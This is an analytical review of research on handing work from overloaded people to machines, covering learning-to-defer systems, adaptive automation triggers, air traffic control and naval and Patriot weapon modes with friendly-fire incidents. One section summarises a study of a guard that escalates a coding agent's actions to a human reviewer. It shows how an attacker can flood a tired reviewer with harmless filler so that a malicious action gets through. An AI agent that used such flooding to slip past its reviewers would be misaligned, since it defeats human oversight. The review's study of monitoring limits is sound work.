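Researchers working on *learning to defer* build software that makes this choice case by case. A classifier proposes an answer, and a second component, the gate, either accepts it or sends the case to a person. Most of these systems don't account for changes in the person's accuracy over the day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that drops this assumption. FALCON counts the cases the person has already handled. In its model, the person's accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. After the warm-up, each case the gate sends to the person therefore makes them less reliable on later ones. FALCON learns when sending a case is still worthwhile, within limits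 on the share of cases people handle.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including colon tissue slides. It was about 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method, averaged over different ways of dividing the work. On one set, with fatigue patterns that the systems had trained on, the advantage grew from 0.8 points when people barely tired to 5 points when they tired quickly.

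The people in these tests were simulated. To model fatigue more realistically, the researchers gave a simulated reader of the colon slides a published decline in radiologists' recall, from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. FALCON again performed better than the alternatives. The fatigue model still assumes that every case is equally tiring and that readers don't recover within a session.

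FALCON is close to a load trigger, because the machine can take on more work as the person tires. It is decent evidence that such a trigger could help with a large volume of familiar cases. But the images don't get harder as the person tires, so the machine's task is no more difficult when it takes over.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address experts' limited capacity rather than their fatigue. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the classifier and each expert are to get a case right. It then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding any expert's workload limit. In simulated bank-fraud reviews with nine synthetic analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives they tried.

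Alves and colleagues also warn that some methods train the classifier and the gate together, without penalising the classifier for mistakes on cases that will go to people. The classifier then specialises in the rest. If people become unavailable, it has to take the cases it handles worst. Such a system could have an excellent record in normal operation and fail as soon as a load trigger activated. DeCCaF instead trains its classifier separately, on all the cases. Anyone judging a handover rule should check how the machine performs on the cases that people usually handle, since its overall accuracy may be a poor guide to this.

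The length of the queue can also guide the choice. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model a social platform where posts wait for human review. Their algorithm sends a post to human reviewers only if the weighted expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the delay it would impose on other posts. The algorithm estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the machine decides more borderline cases as the queue grows.

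They prove that relying only on AI or only on people does badly. Relative to a benchmark with the same limited capacity, the average loss from either policy grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their algorithm, it grows no faster than the square root of that time. If posts stayed in view 100 times longer, the loss could grow a hundredfold under either policy but only about tenfold under the algorithm. However, the model assumes that a completed human review always reveals whether a post is harmful, so it applies when reviewers have a backlog but not when they rubber-stamp decisions.

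### How much to escalate

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) takes account of reviewer fatigue in the oversight of AI agents. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the guard escalated the rest to a person.

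Turan set a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. With these penalties and no allowance for fatigue, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. The guard couldn't catch every dangerous action without also escalating nearly every safe one. Three language models playing reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, so the labels are debatable.

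Turan then added a reviewer who tires. After ℓ escalations, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and settles at 20% after 65. The harm that gets through now includes both the dangerous actions that the guard allows and those that the tired reviewer approves.

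| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, more human review eventually makes the system less safe, because routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous ones need.

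Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless filler, with C = 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 filler actions, and the rate climbed towards a ceiling of 80% as the filler grew. When the guard escalated 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until about 100 filler actions, then reached 10% at around 110 and the same ceiling by 250. Escalating less forces the attacker to use more filler, but doesn't stop one who sends enough of it. The zero success rate implies that the simulated guard always escalates the malicious action. In practice, a guard with a higher threshold would be more likely to let that action through without review.

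Turan assumed the fatigue formula rather than measuring fatigue, says so plainly, and proposes a study with real reviewers to replace it. The flooding figures follow almost directly from the assumption: 88% of 50 filler actions is 44 reviews, which is 19 over capacity, and 19 × 2 points is 38%. The reviewer also never recovers, even after a break. It is plausible that excessive escalation can backfire, but 64% and 72% are not settings anyone should copy.

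The guard can only allow a command or escalate it. It can't refuse an obviously destructive command or hold a doubtful one until the reviewer has rested, although an agent can usually wait. Letting the guard refuse or hold commands might change the best escalation rate considerably.

Even if its assumptions are accepted, the study supports escalating fewer actions, not giving the agent more authority when its reviewer is overloaded. Each simulated guard keeps the same threshold throughout, including the one Turan calls load-aware. At the best settings it lets 28 to 36% of actions through without review, whether the reviewer is fresh or exhausted. This is a standing delegation, and Turan argues that any further delegation should be limited to particular categories of decision, and that the operator should have to consent to it and be able to revoke it.

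## Choosing what triggers the transfer

A handover rule needs a condition that a computer can check while there is still time to act. De Greef and Arciszewski adopt five families of trigger: critical events, people's performance, their physiology, a model of their workload, and combinations of these. The first are event triggers and the rest are load triggers, although a combination can also include events.

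### Five families of trigger

Critical events are the easiest triggers to check. On a warship, the time left to deal with a threat can usually be converted into a distance. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in 30 seconds, so a defence system that needs 30 seconds must take over before the missile is nine kilometres away. The crew can learn this boundary beforehand and watch the missile approach it. But the boundary is the same whether the crew is alert or exhausted.

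Performance triggers activate when people slow down or make mistakes. Experimenters often add a second task, such as watching gauges, and treat mistakes on it as a sign that the main task is using up people's attention. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unfeasible outside the laboratory. A practical system has to judge people on their real work, and it often has no correct answers to check that work against. Performance triggers also always activate late, because the work has to suffer first.

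Physiological triggers also lag behind the load. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their index averaged the previous 20 seconds and updated every two seconds. In a missile engagement that lasts nine to 20 seconds, that average would still include brain activity from before the missile appeared. De Greef and Arciszewski add that people can show strain because they are successfully working harder to keep up. A trigger that responded to strain alone would take work away from people who are keeping up.

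A workload model estimates load from the work itself, such as the number of aircraft on the screen. It can trigger the transfer early, because the work arrives before it overwhelms anyone. However, a model that only counts incoming work gives the same estimate for a fresh crew and a tired one.

Combining measures can make up for the weaknesses of each, but a lot depends on how the designer combines them. As an invented example, suppose a crew is saturated 5% of the time, and two independent measures each detect 80% of the saturated moments but also activate at 10% of the other moments.

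| Rule | Saturated moments detected | Other moments when it activates | Share of activations that come during saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Either measure is enough | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% | 77% |

If either measure alone can trigger the transfer, the rule detects nearly every saturated moment, but about four in five transfers take work from a crew that is coping. Requiring both measures to agree makes most transfers justified, but the rule then misses more than a third of the saturated moments. Real measures overlap, so the differences between the two rules would be smaller.

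### A trigger for a warship's command centre

De Greef and Arciszewski's own trigger combines a workload model with measures of performance. The model comes from M. A. Neerincx, who in 2003 described workload in terms of three factors:

- *Time occupied* is the share of the available time that the work takes up. The naval version assumes that it rises in proportion to the number of tracks.
- *Task switching* is the effort of turning from one thing to another. It also rises with the number of tracks. Moving between different tasks, such as from classifying a track to engaging it, probably takes more effort than moving between two tracks.
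- *Complexity* is how much thought each item needs. Unknown, suspect and hostile tracks count as difficult, and friendly and neutral ones as easy.

In practice, the estimate depends mostly on the number of tracks and how many are difficult. The ship's computer already has both numbers, so nobody needs to wear a sensor. De Greef and Arciszewski don't specify how much weight each factor should have, so a designer can't copy a threshold from their work.

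The performance measures come from comparing the machine's picture with the crew's. The trigger uses both the number of significant differences and the officer's average reaction time to the signals that flag them. Neither measure is reliable alone, because signals are infrequent and reaction times vary widely.

A gap between the crew's picture of the situation and the machine's doesn't show which one is wrong. If the machine classifies decoys as real and the crew doesn't, the gap widens, and the trigger may give more authority to the machine even though it is mistaken. De Greef and Arciszewski accept that person and machine will sometimes disagree, but still treat a growing gap as a sign that the person is struggling.

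A separate safety net covers single missed threats. It can respond to a missile that the crew has not engaged or a track that is still unidentified at a critical range. Another possible boundary is a weapon's minimum range, inside which the ship can no longer use it.

Parts of this design would suit people who review AI agents. Software could count the pending requests and the projects they come from, and calculate the share of requests that are unusual. The gap measure would be harder to copy, because a reviewer who only approves or refuses the agent's proposals doesn't record an independent answer to compare with them.

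### What the two naval experiments found

In experiment I, 18 university students tried to identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles of a simulated ship and to shoot down any that attacked. Each student played three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. They rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds, and the average rating rose significantly from each scenario to the next.

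The model's inputs therefore affect how hard people feel they are working. But the experimenters increased the number of tracks and the number of hostile ones together, so the results don't show how much each contributes. The busiest scenario also had almost four times as many tracks as the quietest, and a working trigger would have to detect much smaller changes.

Experiment II used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, at a realistic workstation connected to a simulated ship. They played 20-minute scenarios involving either conventional warfare or smuggling with the possibility of a terrorist attack. In the smuggling scenarios, which had a larger share of ambiguous tracks, participants left more tracks unexamined, reacted more slowly and had more signals waiting, but they rated their workload no higher.

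De Greef and Arciszewski explain that the participants concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of not identifying everything. One participant admitted that the rating should have been five much of the time, because the work wasn't getting done. This resembles rubber-stamping, and a trigger that relied on self-ratings would have missed it.

Warfare officers also left more signals waiting than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski say this is because officers are trained to focus on possible threats and normally leave the easy tracks to an assistant. If both ranks had the same threshold, the system could misclassify an officer's sensible priorities as overload.

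Eight people are enough to show that self-ratings can fail, but not how often or where to set a threshold. Some statistical tests have about 154 degrees of freedom, so they seem to count repeated readings from the same person as separate evidence, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

The analysis also covers only the runs in which the system did not adapt, so it tests whether the measures respond to difficulty, not whether a handover based on them helps. Performance was clearly better in the runs in which the system did adapt. The trigger in those runs relied mainly on the performance measures, and the experimenters didn't compare it with any other trigger.

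### Who should pull the trigger

A simpler arrangement is to let people ask for help when they want it. Bailey and colleagues compared this with their EEG trigger in two NASA-funded experiments, each with usable results from 36 students. The students kept a moving circle on a target, balanced fuel between tanks and watched for failures in an automated system. The computer could take over the circle task. In one experiment the EEG index controlled when it did so, and in the other the students pressed a key to get ten seconds of help.

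In each experiment, members of a control group received the same schedule of switches as someone in the main group, regardless of their own state or wishes. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Group | Self-rated workload | Tracking error | Fuel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG trigger | 58.6 | 29.8 | 159.8 |
| Control group for the EEG trigger | 63.3 | 28.1 | 146.3 |
| Key press | 73.5 | 33.6 | 182.8 |
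| Control group for the key press | 60.5 | 27.2 | 127.7 |

Bailey and colleagues emphasise that workload was 20% lower with the EEG trigger than with the key. Performance did not differ significantly between those two groups.

The control groups suggest that the EEG trigger was less useful than it first appears. Its users did not differ significantly from their control group on any measure in the table, while the students with the key did significantly worse than theirs on workload and fuel. The experiments are therefore good evidence that deciding when to ask for help takes effort. They are poor evidence that brain activity shows when people need help, because help given at times unrelated to a student's own state worked about as well. The EEG trigger's one advantage was that students inclined to be complacent about automation were more aware of the other displays when their own EEG controlled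 the switching.

Most students with the key used the automation only about 7% of the time. Those who pressed the key more often tracked worse. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to distraction, but students who were already struggling may have pressed it more often.

Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, tested performance triggers for NASA. In the first experiment, 17 students controlled the water levels in two reservoirs while they reset gauges and clicked on warning bars. The computer could take over the gauges, and in one condition the students decided when it would. In others, it took over when a student let a reservoir pass its limits, reacted too slowly four times in a row, or made errors on more than 10% of the gauges.

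No arrangement improved control of the reservoirs, the main task. The hit rate on the gauges was 95% when the trigger was based on all three tasks and students could take the gauges back, compared with 86% when students made every switch themselves. The computer had the gauges for much longer under that trigger, and Montgomery attributes the gain to this.

The drawback of letting the computer control the switching was confusion about who was in charge. On 1.4% of screen updates, students who controlled the switching themselves tried to operate gauges that the computer was already handling. The figure was 6.1% when the computer took over the gauges by itself, and 9.4% when it also gave them back by itself.

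In the second experiment, with 18 students, a new arrangement had the computer sound a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student pressed the key. Two-way switching no longer produced more of these mistakes than one-way switching. Montgomery suggests that taking part in the switch helped students keep track of it. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

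The second experiment also compared a trigger that activated as soon as performance crossed a threshold with one that waited for performance to keep declining over two screen updates. Waiting cut the time the computer handled the gauges by about a fifth and lowered the hit rate only from 93.1% to 91.5%. Students also scored more points with the delayed trigger, but they earned none for gauges the computer reset, and the difference was no longer significant when Montgomery corrected for this. A short wait is probably a good way to avoid needless handovers when a few seconds don't matter.

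In 2012, Sauer and colleagues compared machine-initiated and human-initiated changes in automation under stress. Their 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then worked for four hours, partly in loud noise. Critical events triggered the changes for one group, declining performance triggered them for another, and the third group chose for themselves. No group performed clearly better than the others. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, cites this and related work as showing that people who chose for themselves were more active and self-confident under stress. Performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

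With groups of 12, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation, so the lack of a clear winner doesn't show that the three arrangements are equally good. The anxiety makes sense, however, because a person who knows the machine will step in after a mistake has one more thing to worry about.

### Pooling the experiments

Johnson's meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (Hedges' g), safety-related measures by 0.30 and workload by 0.50. An effect of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it.

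In Johnson's ranking, triggers based on the person's state had the largest benefits, followed by event triggers. Performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent benefits.

This ranking is hard to rely on because the paper gives no separate effect sizes for the trigger types and no results for individual studies. The 95% confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which suggests the figures are rough. Johnson also counts systems as adaptive when people do the switching, so the averages can't show whether the person or the machine should do it. It is reasonable to conclude that adjustable automation usually reduces workload in experiments, but the ranking of triggers is much less certain, especially as Bailey and colleagues' EEG trigger did no better than its control group.

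### Air traffic controllers

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to activate help before workload rises. In *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017), 18 students and staff directed simulated aircraft. The system counted a decision as bad if it increased the number of pairs of aircraft on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the condition, the computer proposed course changes for 30 seconds. It carried out any proposal that the participant didn't reject within 15 seconds.

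When a single bad decision triggered the transfer, the median number of collision-risk alerts per run was zero, compared with two under the more lenient triggers and under manual control. Self-rated workload did not change significantly, but frustration rose. Participants often planned two or three moves ahead, and the computer's proposals interfered with those plans. The strictest trigger also gave the most help, so without a control group like Bailey and colleagues', the experiment can't show whether the timing of the help mattered or only the amount.

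Professionals may hand over more readily than students. In *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route*, de Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2021) asked six professional controllers to share a simulated airspace with a computer. The controllers mostly ignored its suggestions about who should handle which flight and delegated most flights to it, keeping those that needed a change of altitude or an unusual route. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that dividing functions and tasks between person and machine may be the wrong approach, because the two then have to work in sequence. Giving each of them whole flights avoids some of that, and the flights can be divided by difficulty instead of by the controller's workload.

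The most carefully specified recent design is CODA, a digital assistant for controllers. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe it. Most of them work at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, and one is at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. CODA has three modes, each with an "authority contract" that states who may do what:

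- In Manual mode, the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller keeps every task.
- In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task, and the controller has to approve.
- In Proactive-Strong, it takes over a task and notifies the controller, who can veto the change.

The trigger uses three indices: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each is low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in the near future. The score for an index is

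S = w₁ × current level + w₂ × predicted level

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If traffic is medium now but about to become high, equal weights give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. CODA takes the highest of the three scores and moves up a mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. With three indices, two times and three levels there are 3⁶, or 729, possible combinations. The designers therefore also condense the policy into a short decision tree that people can inspect.

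The assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong unless it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This is sensible, because a faulty sensor then reduces the machine's authority. But the estimate doesn't have to show strain. As written, the rule could let heavy traffic alone move the assistant into Proactive-Strong while the controller is fresh and attentive, although Veyrié and colleagues' worked example combines heavy traffic with a strained controller.

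The veto was the weakest part of the prototype. Two experienced controllers reviewed the final version and said the five-second veto window was much too short. One comment was that ten seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted several minutes' notice of mode changes. A longer window only partly solves the problem, because Proactive-Strong is meant for periods when controllers are busy.

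CODA may take over only routine tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. The controller is still responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and CODA may not take over tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict. Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in workshops and did not measure its effect on workload or performance.

None of these studies tested a handover with lives at stake. The Dutch naval experiment came closest, because serving personnel faced simulated attacks. The Delft participants tried to prevent simulated collisions, and much of the other evidence concerns gauges, fuel tanks and reservoirs. The evidence is therefore stronger for using a trigger to share out routine work than for using one to decide who may fire a missile.

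The studies also didn't test how easily somebody could set off a trigger on purpose, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each trigger works.

| Trigger family | Speed | Reliability | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical events | Immediate, and often predictable | High for the event, but it doesn't indicate people's load | Moderate: an attacker may be able to imitate the event |
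| Performance | Slow, because the work has to suffer first | Moderate: varies with role, and the correct answer is often unknown | Easy for the people it measures, who can slow down deliberately |
| Physiology | Seconds or more behind the load | Low by itself, because strained people may still be doing well | Hard for outsiders, easier for the person wearing the sensor |
| Workload model | Fast, and can anticipate a peak | Moderate: can overlook fatigue and differences between people | Easy for anyone who can add tracks or requests |
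| Combination | As slow as its slowest part if all must agree | Potentially the best, but depends on the rule for combining measures | Easy if one measure is enough, harder if several must agree |

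## How naval air defence writes its limits in advance

The US Navy uses rules written in advance, rather than measurements of workload, to settle who may fire in a mass attack. On ships with the Aegis combat system, which connects the radar, the computers and the missiles, officers write down which tracks the ship may engage and under what conditions, then choose how much of the engagement the machine carries out by itself. The problem predates Aegis. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, traces automation in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air.

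### Rules first, then a mode

The Navy calls the written conditions *doctrine statements*. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). Each statement specifies a class of tracks by features such as speed, altitude, range and direction, and sets what the system does with a track that matches. Scharre lists four modes.

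| Mode | What the machine does | What the crew must do before a missile launches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Carry out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decide to fire, and act on it |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the steps | Still take an action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that matches an active statement | Nothing, though the crew can stop it |

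The mode can differ between classes of threat, so a ship might use Auto-Special against fast, low-flying missiles while people still decide whether to fire at aircraft. The crew also has a physical fire inhibit switch that prevents any launch in any mode.

The Navy keeps its real thresholds secret, but an invented statement shows their effect. Suppose it covers tracks that fly faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 100 metres, are closing on the ship from within 30 kilometres, and don't answer the ship's electronic request for identification. A sea-skimming missile at 300 metres a second meets every condition. An airliner climbing through 3,000 metres at 190 metres a second is too slow and far too high. A friendly fighter with a broken transponder would also meet every condition if it came in fast and low, and the ship would fire at it.

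The officers could protect the fighter by excluding the direction from which friendly aircraft return. But every condition that prevents a wrong shot also leaves some real threats for people to handle. In this case, the crew would have to deal with a missile from that direction when they have the least time for it.

Once the mode is on, an event triggers each shot, but officers turn the mode on based on a forecast. Work explains that these automatic modes exist for large air or missile raids that would overwhelm human operators, and officers turn them on because they expect such a raid, with no instrument to measure how busy the crew is.

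Deciding early helps because nobody has to remember to switch modes in the middle of a raid, but the forecast can be wrong. The mode will be off when a missile comes if the crew expected nothing. A crew that expects missiles may leave it on for days while friendly aircraft fly past, and the longer it stays on, the closer it gets to a standing delegation.

### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, assesses the threat and fires. Its effective range is roughly a mile, which a missile at 300 metres a second crosses in about five seconds, too little time to ask a person for approval. The gun evaluates a track by how it moves, for example whether it is closing and could hit the ship. It doesn't check whether the track is friendly, so people have to control that risk by deciding when to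 switch the gun on and by keeping friendly aircraft away from it.

The Army's land-based Patriot gives operators a cruder choice of modes than Aegis does. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two. In semi-automatic mode the system can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile already in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

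Hawley's main complaint about the design is that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Once it is on, the crew has few "decision leverage points", places where a person can influence how the system chooses its targets.

The software's origin partly explains this. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for automatic engagements had been adapted from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the US briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a nearly autonomous system made sense. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, friendly jets and other objects that are easy to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all.

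That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that they needed more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to take part directly. But the Army then took the Scud engagements as proof that automatic mode could be trusted, even though crews had also reported near misses with friendly aircraft.

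The same rule can therefore be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Work's example of a safe case is the CAPTOR mine of 1979, which sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. People had no part in the decision to fire after they laid the mine. But there were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. An air-defence crew has very few such safeguards in a crowded sky.

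### The saturation clause

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives overload as a reason for letting a weapon choose its own targets. The directive normally requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

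The directive exempts weapons for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. The two main limits are that the weapon must be operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop it, and that it may select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Developers still have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Its controls must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. Officials should document, before development and again before fielding, why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

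The "or" in the clause means it covers both attacks too fast for any crew and attacks too big for the crew on watch. In the military sense, a ship's weapons can be saturated as well as its crew. A raid can exceed the number of missiles the ship can guide at once or the number it carries, and automatic firing increases neither.

The clause also doesn't require a raid to be under way, or the crew to be struggling, before somebody switches the weapon to automatic. It concerns what a weapon is for, so it governs what the Pentagon may build and field. Commanders decide when to switch, under their rules of engagement.

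Both limits are weaker than they look. The exemption requires supervision, but it covers the attacks that leave supervisors the least time to supervise. The materiel limit applies only to intended targets, so it does not protect the crew of an aircraft that the system has misclassified as a missile.

The exemption has also grown. In the original 2012 directive, it covered the defence of crewed platforms by weapons on board, and the 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere else. Another paragraph of the 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. That paragraph doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so overload isn't part of the justification for exempting those weapons.

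There is some confusion about how much human involvement the policy requires. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". People usually take "in the loop" to mean that the machine acts only after a person approves. The saturation clause allows a looser arrangement, in which a person watches and can interrupt. Work notes that the directive mandates neither arrangement. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States explained in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

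The text may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since then, or whether the saturation clause will remain.

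The memorandum doesn't mention the clause. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervised automatic mode would easily fit that definition. Loosening the senior review would probably change little for ship defence, which is already exempt, and would have bigger consequences for weapons that attack.

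### Six incidents

The record includes shots that nobody should have fired and cases where defences should have fired but did not. The last column is a judgement about what would probably have happened in a different mode.

| Incident | Who or what made the decision | Would another mode have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | The crew, which left its gun in standby | Possibly: automatic |
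| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | Depends on the rule |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | The gun, in the usual account | Yes: manual |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The crew, relying on the system's classification | Probably not |
| Patriot and the F-18, 2003 | The system, after an order that people misunderstood | Yes: semi-automatic, at a price |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Probably not |

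On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but didn't expect it to attack, because Iraq was not an enemy. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby and never fired.

The crew of the Stark had only one aircraft to watch. They weren't saturated, so a load trigger would have stayed off. The ship lacked an event trigger. Automatic mode might have saved it, but may not have been enough, because the crew hadn't turned the ship to give its weapons a clear view of the missiles. And a gun that can't distinguish friendly craft, left on automatic in a busy gulf in peacetime, would sooner or later have endangered someone else.

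USS Vincennes is the case people usually cite for overload. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, took off and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The captain ordered the crew to shoot it down, and all 290 people aboard died.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Adm. William Fogarty, found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while people in the combat information center were reporting a descent. It attributed the misreporting to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The flight lasted about seven minutes, which is long compared with a missile engagement.

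Under the invented statement above, Auto-Special would not have fired on the airliner, because Flight 655 was flying at around 195 metres a second and thousands of metres up. Under a statement written to stop attacking aircraft, it might well have fired too, and earlier than the crew did. The Vincennes case can show at most that a narrow rule, written calmly and in advance, could have been better than that crew on that morning, not that machines should decide when people are overloaded.

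The opposite error may have occurred in February 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar, while the frigate USS Jarrett was nearby with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. In the usual account, the gun treated the chaff as a target and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. If that is right, the gun had the authority to fire on its own, and manual mode would have prevented the accident but left the Jarrett without its fastest defence during a missile attack. Some people familiar with the incident doubt this account because drifting chaff doesn't move like a missile. They suspect that an operator fired a burst by accident. Nobody has proved either explanation, so I would not draw much from this incident alone.

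In the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, people and machine failed together. Hawley reports that the Army had by then cut both its crews' experience and their training. In the first shoot-down, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself, and Britain's inquiry found that the crew launched once the track had met the criteria. The crew formally made the decision, but they had little to go on except the machine's classification. They were ready to give the approval that semi-automatic mode requires.

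After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The next sequence of events killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare.
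3. The batteries below were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot in the moment.
4. The first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, which didn't exist, and found the F-18.

The commanders had added a human check, but had put it on a switch that nobody thought of as the decision to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have given them the second look they wanted, because an operator would have had to decide explicitly whether to engage, but it is too slow for many real ballistic missiles. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

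The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Each shot needed specific permission, and a ballistic missile often leaves no time to get it. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. The system may still have misidentified aircraft only rarely. Suppose, hypothetically, that friendly aircraft pass through Patriot's coverage 20,000 times in a war and the system mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. That makes two wrong engagements. If the enemy fires only nine missiles, two of the 11 engagements are wrong even though the system classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. An automatic mode meant for mass raids is most dangerous when there are few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

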